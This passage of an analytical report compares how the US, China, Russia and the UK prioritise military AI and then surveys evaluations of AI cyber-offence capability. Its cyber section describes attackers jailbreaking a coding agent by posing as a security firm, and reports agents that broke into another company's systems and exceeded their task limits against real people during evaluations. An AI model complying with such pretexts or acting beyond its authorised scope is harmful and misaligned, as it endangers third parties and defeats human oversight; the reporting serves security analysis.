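In October, Michael said the Pentagon would consider giving up some of its more expensive conventional weapons to pay for drones if Congress refused to fund them, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. That trade would be better evidence of priority than anything in the strategy documents, but it would show how the Pentagon ranks cheap drones, not necessarily frontier AI.

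### The AI office

The AI office's position in the Pentagon hierarchy is another measure of AI's priority. The deputy secretary of defense established the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in December 2021 to spread AI and data tools across the department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The office's head reported directly to the deputy secretary, the department's second-ranking official, until August 2025, when the Pentagon moved the office under Michael.

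This was formally a demotion, since the office now has an extra layer above it. Michael told Congress that the aim was to end fragmentation by putting the department's innovation bodies under one chief. The January 2026 memorandum also gave the office, under Michael, a new power to demand data from the rest of the department. In June 2026, however, Hegseth put autonomous weapons under a new manager who reports directly to Deputy Secretary Steven Feinberg. That manager also took over the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology and which Michael had listed among his own organisations a month earlier.

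The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said existing programmes would continue without interruption, so the new name is not evidence of a higher rank. Outsiders now find it harder to judge how well the office is staffed. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's redesigned website names only Stanley and his deputy, and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who runs the Maven Smart System, the department's flagship AI software. An anonymous source told Vincent that several senior posts were vacant.

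### The Autonomous Warfare Command and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in the peacetime military. He wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army's or Navy's powers to buy equipment and prepare forces. He argued that technology was changing faster than the Pentagon could buy it. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes an interim effort, Project Agincourt, in which operators, engineers and companies will test systems together in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat. Owen West, who heads the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, will lead the project for a year. The Pentagon also plans new career paths for troops who specialise in autonomous systems. Each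 service is to set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

A four-star command is a stronger commitment than a strategy document because it gives a senior officer a lasting interest in arguing for money, but this one does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Project Agincourt's leaders issued the memo two months after the announcement. They aim to choose a commander for the president to nominate by early January and to establish the command by October 2027. They also need Congress to approve the command's special powers, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support there is uncertain. The command has no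 publicly known budget of its own. At an October panel on Project Agincourt, Hegseth promoted a request for about $50 billion for autonomous systems. That money was to come through reconciliation, a route Vought has since given up for the coming year.

Clayton's Super Intelligence Force, created in October 2026, has a wider remit but less evident power. It has no publicly known budget or authority to move money between departments. Its main strength is probably Clayton's access to the president.

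### GenAI.mil and what usage figures leave out

The Pentagon's best evidence that its staff have taken up AI is the use of its chatbot service, GenAI.mil. Michael told Congress in May 2026 that more than 1.4 million people had used the service in its first five months, entering over 65 million prompts. *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) reports that he put the department's total AI users that month at about 1.5 million, up from roughly 80,000 a year earlier.

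Staff adopted the service very quickly but used it fairly lightly. Nearly half of the department's three million staff had tried it, and they averaged about 46 prompts each over the five months, or roughly two a week. That average probably combines a small group of heavy users with many people who logged in once or twice.

Michael's main example of a benefit was an operations order, the document that tells every part of a force what to do. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to draft one for an exercise set in Latin America and the Caribbean. Such an order can exceed 2,000 pages and usually takes a team of technical writers six to nine months, but nine writers finished this one in six weeks. Michael has also said that AI can cut the time needed to draft a report to Congress from 200 hours to five (Fortune, 2026). That would be a significant saving, because Congress required about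 1,400 such reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000.

Both examples concern writing speed, and both come from the official responsible for the programme. Michael did not tell Congress whether the order was as good as an ordinary one, how many errors the staff corrected, or whether the units performed better in the exercise. A fast but flawed order could leave a force worse off. To measure military effect, the Pentagon would have to compare similar units with and without the tools on results such as targets correctly identified or supplies delivered on time.

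GenAI.mil was also on an unclassified network when Michael gave these figures, so they cover little combat planning or intelligence work, most of which takes place on classified systems. Only two weeks earlier, the Pentagon had agreed with eight companies to bring AI to its secret and top secret networks. According to Smith, Michael described combat as the department's main focus for AI, but the usage figures mostly measure office work.

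### What Congress's auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Pentagon carries out its policy on "responsible AI", meaning the design and use of AI systems that are safe, trustworthy and lawful. The Pentagon adopted the policy partly to get AI into use faster, reasoning that troops will use tools they trust. In *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, GAO reported that the department had counted 378 uses of AI as of February and had too few people to manage the policy.

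The AI office's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council of officials from across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, such as writing guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told auditors that they had run into problems during the gap that the council could have helped solve.

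The auditors also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each, with uses ranging from target recognition to surveillance. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the policy. Four said their project's requirements did not match the policy's principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles come from a memo and are not binding rules.

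Ten projects out of 378 are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The vacancies are better evidence of the Pentagon's priorities than of whether its AI is safe, because the services do much of the work of applying the policy themselves. Seven salaries are a trivial expense beside a $58.5 billion request, so money can hardly be the obstacle. Michael said in May that the department had hired several hundred recent graduates as it competed for AI talent and expected to hire hundreds more by the end of the year. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office reorganised under Michael, which suggests that leaders had put speed ahead of oversight.

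The Pentagon agreed with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing needs, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. It may still not act on them. GAO had earlier urged the department to set a timeline for working out who belongs to its AI workforce. In August 2024 the Pentagon promised to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish, and by September 2025 it had sent GAO no further information. GAO has now asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act.

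## How China, Russia and US allies rank AI

China doesn't publish a detailed military budget like the Pentagon's, so outsiders know much more about what its leaders want from AI than about what its armed forces spend on it. The public evidence consists of military doctrine, national plans, purchase notices and a few cases in which the government chose between AI and other goals. Beijing clearly gives AI a very high priority, but mostly for economic reasons.

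### Intelligentised warfare

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), divide their modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation means equipping troops with modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatisation means connecting that equipment through networks, sensors and shared data. Intelligentisation, the newest stage, means using AI and related technologies to interpret the data, speed up decisions and direct weapons more precisely. Each stage depends on the one before. For example, AI needs networks to deliver the sensor data it uses to find targets. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes the second and third stages as the PLA's current focus.

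PLA doctrine treats information as the decisive element of modern war. Its planners aim to paralyse an opponent by striking the points that connect its forces, such as communication networks, sensors and command posts, and want AI to help find them. In a war over Taiwan, for instance, software might combine satellite images with radio signals, work out which ship was relaying data to the rest of a fleet, and recommend a missile strike on that ship alone. The PLA also hopes that AI will make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officer corps, and it would have this motive even if the United States stopped developing military AI.

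Much of this is still an aspiration. The Pentagon's latest annual report to Congress on China's military, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025), mainly covers 2024. It found that the PLA was still working out the theory and doctrine of intelligentised warfare while experimenting with different uses of AI. The Pentagon attributes three goals for 2027 to the PLA: victory over Taiwan, a counterbalance to the United States in nuclear and other strategic fields, and deterrence of China's neighbours. AI is a means to all three rather than a goal in itself, much as it is in American strategies.

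### Industry, defence and general AI in Beijing's plans

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan, translated into English in *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017). The plan aimed for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. It called for AI to be used in national defence as well as in the economy and society, and for military and civilian researchers to share their results. Its reasons for acting included foreign competition, since other major countries were already treating AI as a matter of national strength, along with slower growth, an ageing population and strained public services.

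China's current AI policy, AI Plus, focuses on using the technology. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) names six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. None is military, although the governance section calls for better use of AI in national security. The State Council wants adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) described the 2030 target as integrating AI into 90% of the economy, a much more demanding goal than the policy's.

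In March 2026 China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, calls economic development the country's "central task" and devotes much of a group of chapters on digital technology to AI Plus. The planners give general AI half a sentence, promising to explore "pathways towards" it. They reserve "unconventional measures" for computer chips, machine tools, scientific instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. AI comes first in a separate list of frontier sciences, ahead of quantum technology and nuclear fusion.

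Defence is the fifteenth of the plan's eighteen parts. The section on combat power covers strategic deterrence first, then forces for new domains, unmanned and "intelligent" forces, and upgrades to conventional forces. As with the American lists, the order is weak evidence of rank. The wording is better evidence, because the planners want to "fast-track" the unmanned and intelligent forces but only to "strengthen" deterrence. Janes, a defence publisher, concluded that the move to intelligentised warfare is the plan's military priority.

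China's plan for economic and social development puts industrial use first, treats military AI as an urgent but separate task, and treats general AI as a research interest. But a plan of this kind was always likely to rank them that way, and the PLA does not publish its own detailed plans.

State funding also favours the industrial base. Economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to enikos.gr's *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of New York Times reporting. American private investors put $285 billion into AI in 2025 alone. Miele's *La strategia cinese per l'IA* (2026) reports that China set up an $8.2 billion national AI fund in early 2025, while the latest phase of its state chip fund, from 2024, has $47.5 billion. Chips are needed for cars, phones and missiles as well as for advanced AI, so the larger fund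 is clearer evidence that Beijing values self-sufficiency than that it values AI.

### What the PLA buys

Purchase notices are the closest thing outsiders have to a PLA budget for AI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected two large sets of them from 2023 and 2024, one of requests for bids, which describe what the PLA wants, and one of awards, which name the winning bidders.

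Probasco and colleagues used keyword searches and a language model to find and translate more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the PLA, then read a large subset on command, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. The PLA wanted software to forecast political tension and unrest from news and social media, tools to make and detect deepfakes, and systems that recognise people by their faces or their walk. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon, which suggests that the PLA was running many cheap experiments.

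Many of the PLA's requests were for ways to counter specific American strengths, especially ships, submarines and satellites. This is better evidence of an arms race than either side's slogans, because US forces are shaping what the PLA buys. But it does not show that the PLA would spend less on AI if the US Navy were smaller.

The requests give less evidence on whether hopes of a cyber advantage raise AI's rank in China. They cover both cyberattack and cyber defence, but Probasco and colleagues did not count them by purpose because many were vague or served several purposes. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* cites a March 2025 notice in which a unit in Anhui province sought a cyber range, a simulated network for training. Another document was a request for a system built on DeepSeek, a Chinese company's AI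 model, to command groups of unmanned vehicles. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that named DeepSeek and one that named its rival Qwen, according to Taipei Times (2025). Like the Pentagon, the PLA is adapting models that companies built for civilian customers.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 award notices to see who supplies the PLA. "Military-civil fusion" is Beijing's policy of drawing on civilian companies and universities for defence. State-owned companies and research institutes with old military ties still made up 11 of the 15 largest individual suppliers. But almost three-quarters of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. Together they won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions. Two-thirds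 of those companies were founded after 2010. Awards rose by a fifth, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

The 2,090 notices that stated a value totalled $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. If China spends $300 billion a year on its military, that is roughly 0.09% of two years' spending. This figure is not comparable with the Pentagon's 0.8% or 7.8%, because the notices leave out all classified work and probably most large programmes. They also give a skewed picture of the suppliers. The PLA publishes requests largely to attract companies that have not worked with it before, so newcomers are likely to be overrepresented. Some companies that report no state ownership almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

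The Pentagon can draw on intelligence that academics lack, but its annual report on China's military gives no figure for Chinese military AI spending. The report lists the PLA's AI investments by use: unmanned systems, intelligence, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns. It also found that Chinese language models came closer to the best American ones during 2024, while China remained behind in the most advanced AI chips. AI appears near the end of the report, alongside biotechnology, quantum technology, chips and energy. The report's opening summary gives more space to Taiwan, long-range strikes and Chinese hackers' access to American infrastructure.

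### Is Beijing racing towards human-level AI?

Analysts disagree about how much Beijing wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The United States has less reason to hurry towards AGI if China mainly wants to use AI in its factories than if China is trying to develop AGI first.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that China is racing. It traces this effort from the 2017 plan to an April 2025 meeting where Xi Jinping urged the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, to seize the advantage in AI. The firmest evidence is local: the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed an institute for general AI in 2020, the city adopted measures to promote AGI in 2023, and Shanghai started its own programme in 2025. On this view, China pursues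 AGI and everyday applications together because each helps the other, since applications bring in money and public support and frontier research reduces dependence on foreign technology.

The argument is weaker on national policy. Xi's quoted remarks concern AI in general, and the numerical targets in AI Plus are for adopting devices and agents. The Chinese term for AGI is also ambiguous. Qian explains in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that readers in 2017 could reasonably take it to mean merely "general-purpose AI". That reading does not fit the new Five-Year Plan, which mentions general-purpose models separately.

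The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the story of an AGI race powerful but misleading, and argues that Beijing is planning for long-term development. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, found that Chinese officials are intent on widespread domestic use of AI that the state can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are competing in several other ways while American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars pursuing AGI. The best evidence for this view is that China's plans set dates and percentages for AI adoption but not for AGI.

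Supporters of the two views also interpret the same events differently. When Xi met DeepSeek's founder and other business leaders in 2025, some observers saw state backing for the company's AGI ambitions. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, which is written as a debate, the sceptic replies that the most prestigious seats went to hardware companies such as Huawei and BYD, and that a handshake does not amount to funding.

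China gives priority to diffusion, but the evidence that it has succeeded is mixed. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* found that surveys conflict on which country uses AI more. In one from July 2024, 83% of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones, but other surveys found higher use in the United States. Arcesati also warns in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing's full commitment to the technology does not guarantee results.

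Qian takes a middle position and calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI should come before everything else. In Qian's account, the push for AGI comes from scientists and companies, who present their research as a contribution to AI Plus and whose ideas slowly reach the leadership. Many of these scientists and companies expect AGI to come from robots that learn by acting in the physical world, partly because China has strong manufacturers and too few advanced chips. American laboratories put more hope in AI that writes code and improves itself.

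Chinese developers are also working on self-improving AI, often without mentioning AGI. Qian cites a state-backed institute in Shanghai whose system found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and the company MiniMax, which said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. By November some were speaking more openly. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). That month the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, but it did not call for slower development.

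In 2026 Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but Beijing steered its large technology companies towards domestic suppliers instead, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security website. A government that put AGI above all else would probably have taken the chips. The decision does not show that Beijing is indifferent to AGI, because it may have reasoned that independence would serve it better in a long contest. Together with the plans, though, the decision suggests that in 2026 the Chinese state, though not necessarily every Chinese company, ranked self-sufficiency and industrial use above the quickest route to AGI.

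### Russia and the United Kingdom

Russia ranks AI high in wartime without competing at the frontier. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and in 2019 Russia adopted a national AI strategy. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, its armed forces have largely bought what the front needs: shells, missiles, armoured vehicles and enormous numbers of drones.

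Russian forces use AI mostly in and against drones. For example, software can keep a drone on its target after jamming cuts the link to its pilot. The 2025 US threat assessment treated Russia as a pioneer of AI on the battlefield, particularly in anti-drone work, Defense One noted. Russia's defence ministry set up a centre called Rubicon in 2024 to develop drone technology and tactics, and created a separate branch for unmanned forces the following year.

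Russia has few advanced chips, and sanctions make it hard to get more. Its best-known language models, from Sberbank and Yandex, trail American and Chinese ones. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding an Nvidia computing module inside the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can choose targets by itself. Russia can therefore build useful AI weapons from small, imported parts, but it cannot train frontier models on them. It emphasizes drones both because it wants them and because it can make them.

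The United Kingdom has more money and better access to chips, but it doesn't aim for military leadership in frontier AI either. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for much faster adoption of AI and autonomous systems. It proposed a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons by 2027. It also proposed an army in which crewed vehicles provide about 20% of combat power, reusable drones 40% and expendable weapons 40%. The government accepted all 62 of the review's recommendations.

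Nuclear weapons still got more of the money that came with the review. The government promised £15 billion for nuclear warheads over the parliament, compared with £1 billion for the targeting web and more than £4 billion for autonomous systems. In July 2025 it launched UK Defence Innovation, an agency with £400 million a year to get new technology into service, and in September it announced a partnership with Palantir, the American company that makes the Maven software. But it missed its autumn 2025 deadline for the investment plan that was meant to show how it would pay for the review. Britain ranks AI highly as a military tool and is content to buy much of it from American companies.

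### American beliefs about Chinese priorities

China's 2017 plan set the goal of world leadership in AI by 2030, which gives fairly good support to the US intelligence judgement that Beijing wants to overtake the United States in AI by that year. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called AI the main battleground of China's competition with the United States. It also reported that Beijing had no intention of slowing down.

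There is less evidence that Beijing is racing towards AGI as a finishing line. Some of those who promoted this belief had a stake in it. The Wire China points out that AI companies including OpenAI used the threat of losing to China to argue for new energy infrastructure, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* disputes that there is a finishing line. AI develops continuously and rivals can copy it, so a lead may not last, as with the American nuclear monopoly, which ended after four years.

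Americans also tend to overstate how quickly China can turn civilian AI into military power. The Cipher Brief claims that China could put its technology companies to work for its military "tomorrow". The CSET studies do show private companies winning many PLA contracts, but the process is slower, with the PLA advertising mostly small projects and comparing bids. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* complains more generally that Americans mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and single examples for the whole picture. For instance, a request for software to control 80 aircraft shows only that someone in the PLA wanted it.

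China's focus on factories and hospitals is not reassuring, because Chinese laboratories are automating their own research whatever the Five-Year Plan emphasises, and the PLA can adapt the resulting models. Estimates in 2026 of how far Chinese laboratories trailed the American frontier ranged from two or three months, according to the Asia Society, to about seven, in an Epoch AI figure cited by The Cipher Brief. These estimates do not show how large a lead would let the United States slow down. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead for that reason, and none of them had a clear answer.

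## Technical tests: how large a cyber advantage AI gives

US strategies and budgets show little sign that hopes of a cyber advantage had raised AI's rank among US military priorities by early 2026. Tests published since April 2026 give governments much stronger reasons to expect such an advantage, but they cover some parts of a cyber operation far better than others.

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend, such as read private files. An exploit is a program or method that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Developers correct vulnerabilities by issuing patches, which protect only the users who install them. A zero-day is a vulnerability the developers do not yet know about. Spies and criminals value zero-days because no patch exists.

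Finding a flaw is only one part of an operation. Attackers also have to get into a network, move between machines, gain administrator privileges and avoid detection by defenders before they steal or damage anything. An AI model could be excellent at finding flaws and poor at the other steps.

### Finding flaws and writing exploits

Capture-the-flag exercises are a common test of single hacking skills, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve hidden text. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on one such test, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% a few months later, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured similar progress in frontier models. Their success rate on its apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department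 for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. A model also completed one of its expert-level tasks for the first time that year. But the solver in these exercises knows there is a flaw to find, because somebody planted it.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it announced in April 2026, on real software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes the method. Researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration of the flaw. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most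 likely to contain flaws. Another copy then reviewed each report and discarded trivial ones.

Mythos Preview found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD found this flaw and produced several dozen other findings, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

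The model's advance in writing exploits was even larger. Given a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Browsers normally confine that component, so an attacker would usually need further exploits to take over the whole computer. Mythos Preview also combined exploits in this way, and in one case it linked four vulnerabilities to break out of a browser's confinement. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that this ability to build complete chains of attack worried Anthropic more than the discovery of flaws.

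At first, outsiders could check few of these results because developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, and Anthropic withheld details of the rest so that nobody could exploit them. However, the company hired security professionals to examine 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases. Not every flaw is very useful to an attacker. For example, the model found a serious flaw in the software that separates customers' programs in cloud data centres but could not build a working exploit for it.

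Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A company that builds a better programming assistant is therefore likely to produce a better hacking tool, even if no government asked for one.

### From single tasks to whole networks

To test longer operations, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. "The Last Ones" imitates a small company's network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed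 on "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, after getting stuck in the ordinary office systems it had to get through before reaching the industrial equipment.

Anthropic's lead over its American competitors was brief. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April 2026, averaged 71.4% on the institute's expert-level tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved Cooling Tower as well, which no other model had done, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

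The institute also estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete at a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The two models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in the test set, so the institute could no longer measure their limits well.

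Neither of the two early ranges had defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore spent five months building a harder one, "Zero Energy", with help from the security company SpecterOps. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with encrypted internal traffic, automated protection on its computers and a dedicated machine for administrators. The builders left no deliberate way in. They told the models to take administrative control of the research systems and gave them no further guidance.

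AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the fastest run lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

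| Simulated network | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

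The institute called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. Larger budgets, better supporting software or a human partner could improve the results. But a setup error made the test easier than its designers intended, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The error gave the models extra access to internal systems at the start, though no login details. Most real attackers would have to gain that access first. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows's main security features, and the network had no cloud services, which most companies now use.

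The test's largest gap was that it had no security team. The network had automated protection, but nobody to investigate an alert, disconnect a machine or change a password. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, said the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves, since many are less secure than the simulation.

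For military planners, the results are good evidence about ordinary company networks, including those of smaller defence suppliers, but weak evidence about classified military networks, which are usually separate from the internet and which none of these ranges imitated.

OpenAI's risk ratings have risen with the results. In December 2025 the company was preparing for models with "high" cyber capability, meaning they could develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or substantially help with stealthy intrusions. In November 2026 it rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", a higher level, and AISI considered the Zero Energy results consistent with that rating.

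### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed the best-known case of state use of AI in hacking, a spying campaign that it had detected two months earlier and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got the model to comply by posing as a security firm testing defences. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

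That percentage measures how much labour the attackers saved, not how well they did. They got into only a few of their targets, and the model's output sometimes included login details that did not work, so people had to check its results. But the case matters for great-power competition because it suggests that a rival state was using an American company's model for espionage, and that the US lead in frontier AI did not give Washington exclusive use of it.

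In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. In a separate serious incident at AISI, agents exceeded the limits of their task and acted against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and introduced tighter internet controls and live monitoring. These incidents are evidence that agents' capabilities extend beyond simulations. They also show a risk for armed forces, because an agent that attacks targets nobody chose could expose an operation or start a crisis.

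More recent attacks rely mostly on volume. The NCSC has observed a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers combine legitimate security-testing software with cheap open models, or buy access to other models from illegal resellers. They exploit known flaws, but faster, more persistently and at low cost. Some victims lost services or suffered a breach.

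The centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects much more of this. In a speech on November 3, he blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long, rather than new attack methods invented by AI. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reported that his agency warned of such an attack in that period and considered China best placed to carry it out.

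### Copies, access, patches and the length of a lead

States already employed excellent hackers before 2026, but only a few. Training one takes years, whereas a state can run as many copies of an AI model as its chips allow. At the median price for GPT-6.2 Astra, a thousand successful runs against networks like Zero Energy would cost about $168,000, roughly the yearly pay of one experienced specialist. This excludes the work of getting in and staying hidden. The estimate still suggests that chip supply could matter in a cyber conflict, to the advantage of the United States, even after rivals' models become equally good.

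A state gains more from a model that its rival does not have. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing. Anthropic presented this as a step towards giving defenders a lasting advantage. GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within weeks, so restricting access to Mythos Preview could not keep the capability scarce for long.

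Exclusive access helps defenders only if they use the time to fix flaws, which is slow. A developer has to confirm a reported flaw, correct it without breaking something else and publish the patch, and then every user has to install it. Anthropic's disclosure rules allow up to 135 days before it publishes details. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one by morning. Patches can also help attackers, who can study them to find the original flaw and attack users who have not installed them. Mythos Preview could turn these known flaws into exploits too. Haigh now advises organisations to patch within hours rather than days.

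The United States and China run much of the same software, so if an American agency reports a zero-day to the developer, the patch also protects Chinese users. If the agency keeps the flaw secret for its own operations, American companies stay exposed, and a rival with a similar model may find the same flaw. A country that leads in finding vulnerabilities therefore cannot fully use the same discovery for both offense and defense.

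How long a lead lasts depends heavily on open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify these models because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The leading ones are Chinese. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of them with older closed models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best models of four months earlier on single tasks. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025.

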